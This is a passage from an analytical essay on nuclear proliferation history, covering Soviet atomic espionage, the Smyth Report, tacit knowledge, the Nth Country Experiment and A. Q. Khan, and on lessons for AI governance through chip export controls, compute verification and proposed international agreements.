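Export controls could also explain some of the same cases. Hymans doubts that they caused the slowdown, because they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after it began. He is right about the full system, but suppliers had already become more cautious after India's test in 1974. The Acronym Institute notes that they suspended the kind of technical help India had received, and that Canada cut off fuel for Pakistan's power reactor. Controls can therefore explain part of Pakistan's delay, but they explain little about North Korea, which built its plutonium plants largely by itself from published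 designs.

Poverty explains less about slow or failed programs than it seems to. China built its bomb in nine years despite a terrible famine, while Iraq and Libya had oil money and failed. Libya lacked enough trained people. Experience running a research reactor did not guarantee speed either, since most of the states that started after 1970 had years of it and the first three had none.

Differences in urgency matter more than Hymans allows. He argues that leaders lose interest because a project is going badly, and that France did well with only lukewarm support from its leaders. But the United States would hardly have paid for three enrichment methods at once without fearing that Germany would get the bomb first. India had no such fear. It took ten years, even though it started with separated plutonium, which no other state on Hymans's list had.

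None of these explanations covers all ten of the projects begun since 1970. The table gives the most likely reason for each result.

| Project | Why it was slow, stopped or succeeded |
|---|---|
| Libya | Weak institutions and too few trained people |
| South Korea | American threats and guarantees |
| Pakistan | Slowed by tighter export controls, but protected by an ally |
| South Africa | Hid successfully and had capable engineers |
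| Yugoslavia | Poor organisation, on Hymans's account |
| Brazil | Little need for a bomb, then a civilian government that did not want one |
| North Korea | Built its own plants, with delays from diplomacy and failed tests |
| Iraq | Poor oversight and secrecy, then defeat in war |
| Iran | A political decision to stop organised weapons work, with outside pressure |
| Syria | Israeli bombing |

Bad management is therefore a leading explanation for what happened in Libya and Yugoslavia and for much of Iraq's delay, but not for most of the other projects. Iran's progress since 2012 also counts against the strongest version of Hymans's argument. He stressed that year that Iran had needed 25 years to begin accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent, but by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

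### Whether an industrial state could do it in three years

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear weapons programme, claim in *The Nuclear Express* (2009) that any well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination could have a bomb in less than three years. They think it would take less time if the country already had enrichment plants or reactors producing plutonium. Hymans quotes the claim as an example of the conventional wisdom he rejects.

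No project on Hymans's list took less than three years, and even the United States, with almost unlimited resources, needed that long. The fastest project since 1970, South Africa's, took five. But the later projects are a poor test of Reed and Stillman's claim, because their examples include Germany and Japan, and no country with that much industry has made a full effort since the 1960s. Japan also has tonnes of separated plutonium, while nearly every state on the list had to spend years producing its first few kilograms. A determined Japanese government might prove Reed and Stillman right. The record gives much less reason to expect such speed from a country that still has to build its plants, train its engineers and keep the work secret.

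## How much espionage speeds up a programme

A government can try to get a bomb sooner by stealing what another country has learned. The Soviet Union did this on the largest scale, through spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design. A CIA-published review of a biography of the physicist Klaus Fuchs calls the test the direct result of that spying. Most historians of the Soviet programme think the spies mattered less than that, but they disagree about how much less.

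### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs was probably the most valuable of the Soviet Union's atomic spies. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project and offered his help to Soviet intelligence. In late 1943 Britain sent him to the United States, where he worked on uranium separation in New York and then on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets while on leave in October 1944. He said he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, spied for his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

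The Soviet Union had other spies in the Manhattan Project. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), recorded by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian describes one of them, Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design the plants at Oak Ridge. Historians identified another spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only recently, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). There may have been more, because very little has come out about the agents who worked for Soviet military intelligence.

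John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev count about 10,000 pages of technical material. It covered the design of the plutonium bomb, methods of separating uranium, plans for production plants, and the properties of plutonium, which Soviet scientists had no samples of. That many pages could include a good deal of ordinary engineering.

Fuchs and Hall each supplied the plutonium design, and neither knew that the other was spying. This mattered because Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected a trap. *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) recounts that a British report explaining why a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because Beria doubted the source and partly because the German army was approaching the city. A second source makes deception less likely. To use invented numbers, if Moscow saw a one-in-five chance that any one spy was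 passing on false plans, and the two spies were truly independent, the chance that both were doing so was one in 25.

Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. According to a summary of Holloway's work by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and left the physicists to do the work themselves. Many of them assumed that another Soviet team had already tackled the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

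### Why security failed against an ally

American security officers were looking mainly for German spies. The Soviet Union was an ally, and few officials yet considered it a serious enemy. Haynes ranks it fourth among the officers' wartime targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also worried that Congress might cut off his funding if it learned how much he was spending. Measures that kept politicians and reporters from hearing about the project did little to stop a scientist who already worked there from spying.

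The project also needed nearly all the good physicists it could find, and a fair number of them sympathised with communism. Turning away all the sympathisers would have slowed the work.

The army and the FBI shared the job of catching spies but did not cooperate well. The FBI took a couple of years to discover that the Manhattan Project existed, because the army had not told it. Haynes describes teams from both meeting in a restaurant doorway after each had followed the same chemist to lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer. They did catch some people. When the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a Soviet officer, the army called him up for military service and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. But they did not identify Fuchs until 1949, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test.

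### What the Americans published themselves

According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), Groves released a history of the project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. He was willing to publish the general picture because he thought journalists would soon put it together anyway, but he wanted to keep the details secret. Readers of the Smyth Report could learn that both uranium and plutonium had worked, roughly how the Americans had produced them, and how large the effort had been, but very little about the plutonium bomb itself.

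Critics of the Smyth Report thought the general picture it gave would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks they were more right than Groves. Soviet managers used the report as a list of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers, who could not see the stolen papers. The translators were careful. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian edition included a sentence the American editors had cut from their second edition, about an unexpected problem at the Hanford reactors. The book circulated widely, and the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading it in a labour camp and lecturing on it to his cellmates.

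Without any spies, the Soviet Union would still have had the Smyth Report and would have known from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. By then, Soviet leaders had known a lot about the American project for years but had not treated their own as urgent. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

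### How many years the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway writes that the best estimates give 1951 or 1952 as the date by which the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence about the American one. Counted from 1945, the programme would then have taken six or seven years instead of four. If spying saved s years, the proportion saved is

s / (4 + s)

so two years is a cut of 33 per cent and three years is a cut of 43 per cent. The percentages depend on the starting date. Stalin first authorised a small research project in September 1942, and counted from then, the cut is only 22 to 30 per cent.

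Other estimates are lower. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, said spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

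| Estimate | Years saved | First Soviet bomb without the spying | Cut in time since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by History Today, for Fuchs alone | 0.5 to 2 | 1950 or 1951 | 11 to 33% |
| Dean, for Fuchs alone | 1 to 2 | 1950 or 1951 | 20 to 33% |
| Flerov | At most 1 to 2 | 1950 or 1951 | 20 to 33% |
| Holloway | 2 to 3 | 1951 or 1952 | 33 to 43% |

These are all informed guesses. A CIA estimate from July 1949, quoted by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*, agrees with Holloway, but probably only by coincidence. Analysts who did not yet know about Fuchs thought a Soviet bomb impossible before mid-1951, but the CIA based its forecasts on a mistaken view of Soviet uranium supplies.

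Gordin doubts that the spies necessarily saved any time. Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data, which took a lot of work. Kaiser describes how managers gave the same material to rival teams, telling one that it was reliable and another to find its flaws. The Soviets also had to work with different explosives, adhesives and wiring, so they could not simply follow American plans. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

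Khariton had a stake in the bitter dispute in Russia over who deserved credit for the bomb, which Holloway describes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible, which angered the scientists. Even so, the scientists admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed.

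Gordin concedes that the spies saved the Soviets a great deal of uncertainty. A team repeating an experiment that it knows worked elsewhere will not abandon the whole approach after one bad result. Checking an answer is also usually quicker than finding one. So espionage probably saved the Soviets some time, though nobody can show that it saved as much as three years.

Haynes, by contrast, says that spying let the Soviets build their bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans had needed. He is wrong about the time, since the Soviet crash programme took about a year longer than the Manhattan Project. His claim about manpower is doubtful too, given the size of the Soviet workforce, though about half of it was mining or looking for uranium.

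How much time a stolen design saves also depends on how long the rest of the programme takes. A bomb requires both a finished design and enough fissile material. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that producing the plutonium takes four years, and that designing the bomb over the same period takes three years with stolen plans and five without. The theft saves two years of design work but brings the bomb forward by only one year. If the designers could have finished in four years on their own, the theft would not bring the bomb forward at all.

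Production problems delayed the Soviet bomb. Kurchatov had promised one for 1947, but his first production reactor had to shut down for a year. Enrichment went even worse, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type. This makes his date of 1951 or 1952 for a bomb without espionage more plausible, because the Soviets could have built a uranium bomb at about that time even without the plutonium design. But they might have worked out the plutonium design sooner by themselves. Spies had also helped with enrichment, so without them the uranium might have arrived later.

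### Skills that documents do not contain

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the best-known explanation for why copying takes so long. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that building a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, so a country that has only documents must redevelop many of the skills.

The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had the fissile material. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos for that reason, as MacKenzie and Spinardi mention in The Independent. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Khariton also underestimated the work, even though he had the American design. He asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number.

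Britain is a useful comparison because it had experienced scientists as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and when the United States ended its cooperation in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered. Fuchs contributed a good deal, because he had been spying and remembered the work very well. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the argument, they hoped to copy the American bomb without repeating the work, but it took them five years, from 1947 to 1952. An early plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but by 1952 there were more than 5,000, excluding industrial workers. No one in the British team had seen every part of the original project, and people who knew what a component should look like often did not know how to make it.

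Experience may still have helped Britain, because other things slowed its programme. Britain spent less on making fissile material, other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and the team changed the design for safety reasons. The Soviet Union finished faster with documents alone because Stalin gave the project whatever it needed. The comparison shows that experienced people are no substitute for resources.

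Another example, from Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is weak because the laboratory had deliberately chosen new designs. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed even though it could use everything that Los Alamos had written down, and one explosion was so feeble that it left the test tower standing. These failures are little evidence of how hard it is to copy an old design. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that nearly all first tests by other countries seem to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of their argument.

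They also admit that they cannot separate the time a country spent on design from the time it spent waiting for fissile material. Skills can become less important as companies start selling machines that do the work. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of experience makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but will not stop a government that has enough time and money.

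### Three young physicists and a paper bomb

An American weapons laboratory tried to find out how much protection secrecy gave by hiring three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). From May 1964 to April 1967, the physicists tried to design a bomb using only unclassified information.

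Participants in the 1960s Nth Country Experiment succeeded in designing a nuclear device after about three years of part-time work, according to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive. The Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that the participants learned their device, if built, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

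So by the mid-1960s a government could not rely on secrecy about basic design to keep other countries from getting the bomb. This is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the three men produced only a paper design and did not have to make the fissile material, shape the parts or assemble anything. Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8* (2012), considers a paper design trivial compared with that work. The experiment also came two decades after Hiroshima, when much more had been published and everyone knew that a bomb was possible, so a stolen design was less useful by then than in 1945.

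### Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs, which were closer to the real bottleneck in building a bomb. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a European company enriching uranium for power reactors. Security was lax, partly because the Netherlands had no bomb programme to protect. Khan copied the designs, learned which firms made the parts, and went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975.

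A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs came from a working enrichment industry, but Pakistan still needed years to use them. It first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978 and, by most accounts, was not producing weapon-grade material until the early 1980s. Even with Chinese help, more than eleven years passed between Khan's departure from the Netherlands and his 1987 claim that Pakistan could build a bomb.

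The theft may still have been decisive. American pressure was closing off Pakistan's other route, through a French reprocessing plant, and Pakistan had little experience with centrifuges. Without Khan it might have taken much longer, or failed. Khan also brought back his own training and contacts, while Fuchs had sent Moscow only documents.

The Chinese weapon design that Pakistan later received seems to have helped less. American officials quoted by MacKenzie said that Pakistan needed several years to master it, even though China had already tested the weapon. One of them said that having a design does not guarantee success at the first attempt. Dennis thinks the design did very little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

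### Whether a year or two changed history

Even a small saving of time can matter a great deal if something important happens in the time saved. The usual example is the Korean War. Stalin had refused repeated requests from Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, to support an invasion of the South, but he agreed in early 1950. According to Haynes, Stalin gave three reasons: the communist victory in China, an American speech that left South Korea out of the area the United States would defend, and the Soviet bomb, which made an American nuclear attack less likely.

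The argument does not depend on Holloway's higher estimate. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. If spying saved even one year, then without it the test would have come after the invasion, and Stalin would have had no bomb when he decided whether to back it.

It is less clear that Stalin would have decided differently. The other two reasons would have been just as strong, and the Soviet Union had tested only one bomb by then, so it could hardly have matched an American attack. He had also said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. But he had refused Kim before and was cautious about fighting the United States directly. Spying may well have made the war more likely or brought it forward, but the evidence does not show that it caused the war.

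### When stolen knowledge helps

The Soviet Union gained a lot from its spies because its scientists already knew almost enough to build a bomb without them. Before the German invasion in 1941, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material, not tons. When Kurchatov read the British report in late 1942, he saw at once that good physicists had written it. Libya, by contrast, later bought a weapon design from Khan's network but had hardly anyone who could use it.

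Materials mattered at least as much as documents, since reactor plans were of no use without uranium. In 1945 Khariton helped to find about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is as much time as all of Fuchs's spying saved by some estimates.

The recipient must also trust the source enough to act, and in 1941 Beria did not. But a trustworthy spy can still pass on a mistake. Fuchs gave the Soviets early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The ideas were genuine, but the design did not work. Holloway reports that Soviet scientists kept trying to make a version of it work until early 1954. The hydrogen bomb they tested in 1953 used a different design, by the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov.

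## Nonproliferation as a model for governing AI

People who treat advanced AI as a proliferation problem hope that chips can be to AI what fissile material is to the bomb: an essential ingredient that is hard to make, hard to hide and impossible to send electronically. Spies gave the Soviet Union plans for a bomb, but they could not send it uranium. Similarly, a rival might learn everything about how a leading company trains its models and still lack the chips to do the same. Whoever controls the chips could then decide who trains such models and on what conditions.

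Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes 90 per cent of them, and that ASML of the Netherlands is the only company able to build the lithography machines used to make them. The United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that control nuclear exports, has a harder job. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the goods on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other, but even they accept that both depend on finite physical inputs.

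### Chips compared with fissile material

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that, of the inputs needed to train a model (compute, data, algorithms and skilled people), only compute has all four properties that make an input practical to control.

Compute is detectable, at least on a large scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. An owner might hide one underground or inside a factory, though nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. It is harder to tell what a data centre's chips are computing, because satellite images don't show it.

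Compute is also excludable, which means its owner can keep others from using it. A chip running one company's job cannot run another's at the same time, and a data centre can cut off a customer. By contrast, anyone can use a published algorithm, and many people can use it at once. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

It is quantifiable too, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report. Sastry and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second at best, and that training uses about 30 per cent of that. The run would therefore take

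10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 3.9 million chip-days. A company with 39,000 of these chips could finish in 100 days, while one with 1,000 would need more than ten years. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can rule out a run of that size without seeing any of its code.

The fourth property, concentrated supply, makes the other three more useful, because a government that wants to track chips can start at a handful of factories. It could also leave ordinary computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

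Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges rather than to uranium. In their analogy, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium the plant produces. They admit that the match is loose. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips give off none. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model.

The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied, while enriched uranium cannot. A bomb design is of little use to a state without fissile material, but someone with moderate skill can use published or stolen weights and skip training, the step that needed all those chips. Chip controls therefore depend on how well the companies that have already trained powerful models protect their weights, and on what those companies choose to publish.

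The controls also weaken with time. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute and money needed to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing the most compute, so a government could lose control of older models but keep control of the newest. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

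Sastry and colleagues suggest that chip controls may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. Miller argues that delaying a bomb is useful because the government may lose interest in the meantime. This argument is weaker for AI, since almost every government and company will still want capable models in five years, and the models will be cheaper by then. Delay is useful mainly if people use the time, for example to build defences against what the models can do.

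### What inspectors would need first

Denying chips to some countries does not restrain the countries that have them. Those countries would have to agree on limits and check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nuclear inspections to see whether this is realistic.

In the method he considers, each chip would carry a built-in mechanism, such as a log of its activity that shows any tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were unaltered and in the locations their owners had declared, then use the logs to see whether the owners had followed the rules.

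Baker expects three main objections and finds a nuclear precedent for overcoming each. The first is that governments and companies will fear spying, but Russia and the United States let each other's inspectors count a missile's warheads under a soft cover that hid their design, and nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are. The second is the cost of inspections, which he roughly calculates would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only very large training runs in data centres. The third is that there are no laws or habits to build on, but the IAEA also started without them. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors, and it took decades to extend them to every declared facility and then to the search for secret ones.

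Before an AI treaty could work this way, engineers would need a method of checking chips that protects their users' secrets, resists tampering and costs little enough to accept. Governments would also need to set up a small, incomplete inspection system early, with powers that could grow. Baker draws this lesson from the 1990s, when the IAEA could quickly start using powers it already had, while changes that each country had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

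Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear agreement succeeded despite one at least as great. This test is fair for each difficulty alone, but an AI treaty would face all of them at once. He also concedes that governments give AI security a lower priority and so will probably give up less for it. His point about disclosed locations looks weaker than it did in 2023, because Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared. A government that feared attacks on its data centres might reasonably hesitate to disclose where they are.

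Chip logs also provide only limited evidence of what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that would identify a harmful system before it does harm. The number of operations in a training run is a much rougher guide to a model's capabilities than a uranium sample's enrichment level is to what its owner could do with it.

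### The IAEA's own record

One objection to copying the IAEA is that it has often failed to catch states that cheat, and has struggled to stop those it caught. Baker's evidence supports the first claim. He cites a count of seven states that pursued the bomb while they were NPT members. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that ordinary safeguards missed, and part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting.

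Inspectors did much better at the places they were supposed to watch. No state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Baker adds that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty. But a member can still make progress towards a bomb. Years before North Korea left the treaty in 2003, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The Additional Protocol, which was meant to close the gap in detecting undeclared work, has hardly been tested. On Baker's reading of Iran's intentions, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a bomb while applying the protocol. Inspectors found traces of undeclared work there but could not get a full explanation.

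The negotiators of the original safeguards left the gap partly by choice. They assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret plant, and they thought governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere. An AI agency would repeat the mistake if it inspected only declared data centres.

Enforcement is a separate problem. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it, and referring Iran to the Security Council has not restored the inspectors' access. Under most proposals for AI, the countries that supply chips would stop selling them to a violator, which they could do without a Security Council vote. But the penalty would take effect slowly. Washington had leverage over Taiwan because reactors need new fuel, whereas chips already installed keep working, so a cut-off would mainly deny a country the next generation of chips.

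### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Baker treats secrecy largely as an engineering problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks that solving it may not be enough. Daley considers an agreement under which China and the United States could keep training AI systems but would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Each would get warning of what the other was doing, which both might want, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

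His first warning from arms control is that the information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. Missile silos were fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and have only one use. Biological weapons are very hard to monitor because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster of AI chips falls between the two, since it is as visible as a silo but may be doing commercial, scientific and military work in the same week. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under the limit may also learn how the company trains its models and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

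The second warning is that better analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if someone combined it with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The other side can also store the data and study it later with stronger AI. Counting warheads under soft covers doesn't create this problem, because inspectors learn little beyond the number of warheads.

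Third, states have to judge how much certainty is enough, because measurement cannot settle it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. Later that year they signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the kind that required inspections. American opponents of a full ban had stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain how easy it would be in practice, and each side of the debate chose the assumptions that suited its case.

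Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. Suppose China, fearing espionage, agrees to report only whether each cluster has kept to the limit. American senators object that these reports cannot rule out a hidden run, so they demand detailed logs. The logs would show which clusters serve the Chinese military, so China offers less than before. Better technology may not settle the dispute, because it makes any leaked information more valuable.

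He proposes that monitoring systems should be "filterable", so that the inspected country can verify what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants both sides to test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether filtering would work against a determined state. He also thinks training compute will be useful to measure only temporarily, because models can gain abilities from extra computing after training. Monitoring also has to detect an illegal training run before someone copies the finished model, or the warning comes too late.

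He deliberately chose a hard example, one involving the two leading rivals. A small country that wants to import chips has less to hide and more reason to accept inspection, so the nonproliferation model better suits its relationship with its supplier. The NPT itself imposes far heavier obligations on states without nuclear weapons than on the five it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

### Who would pay

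The best-known institutional proposal is an IAEA for AI. OpenAI's founders suggested one in 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Belfield's version, each country would first regulate its own largest training runs. An international agency would check those rules and, like the IAEA, promote research and share benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the NPT, would deny advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified.

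O'Keefe's Chips for Peace takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would commit to regulating dangerous AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI, and keeping chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of both chips and cloud computing.

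Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, propose a system they call NPT+, in which a few great powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading further. They would compensate the countries they shut out, perhaps by letting them use the models through controlled online services.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further than any of these. They would limit the size of training runs, track chips to verify the limits, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They say the political will for this does not yet exist.

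| Proposal | What participants accept | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National rules that an agency certifies | AI companies, and states that fail certification |
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules, benefit-sharing and denial of chips to outsiders | The states that gain most from AI, which fund the sharing, and outsiders |
| NPT+ | Norms of use for the few, abstention for the rest | Excluded states, with some compensation from the club |
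| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Limits on training and research | Leading developers and their governments |

NPT+ would require the least of powerful states, so it may be the easiest option to achieve. Emery-Xu and his co-authors call it the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. They find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they note that intrusive IAEA monitoring has applied largely to regional powers. But if the main danger is a race among the leading developers, a treaty that does not restrict them would do little to reduce it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors do not claim that it would, and they conclude that it is too early to say which model will suit AI.

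The club would also be unpopular with those outside it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and warns that a club of advanced states risks widening global inequality, a complaint people also make about the NPT. She also reports an argument that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China and the United States have no comparable shared view of AI.

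To offset the inequality, O'Keefe proposes generous compensation, which could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. He acknowledges that a country could break the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, as India did with its Canadian reactor. Access over the internet can be withdrawn, which makes it safer for the supplier but less valuable to the recipient. O'Keefe also warns that governments have often been reluctant to fund arms control, and that they may regulate their own military projects less strictly than they regulate private companies.

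### The rules in force in December 2026

Governments have so far adopted one part of this model, the denial of chips. The American controls began with a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised a year later. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 to clarify this, amid questions about Chinese companies' operations in countries such as Malaysia.

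The United States has relaxed some controls while tightening others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China. Officials now judge each application separately. The rule requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough supply, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

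The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers renting chips. A company that cannot buy chips can often use them over the internet, in a data centre in another country. The rule aims to close this loophole in the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, and chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

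The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the calculation above, 750 H100s would need about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though they could finish many smaller jobs much sooner.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The controls already covered roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they meet reporting requirements. Private firms do much of the checking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

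Limits on foreign access to the models themselves are much looser. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of chips and of models above a compute threshold, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The government never enforced it, and the November rule repealed it. The new controls apply to chips and computing power, and affect models only indirectly, when a customer uses a large amount of that power to train or provide models for a company from a restricted country.

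These controls resemble the nuclear suppliers' lists of the 1970s more than the NPT. A country cannot qualify for chips by adopting safety rules, as it could under Belfield's or O'Keefe's plan, because licences depend mainly on where a company is headquartered and what the chips are for. The exempt American companies do not have to show that their models are safe. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which it is trying to do. O'Keefe thinks that success would seriously weaken an agreement like Chips for Peace unless China joined.

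## International ownership and deterrence as models for AI

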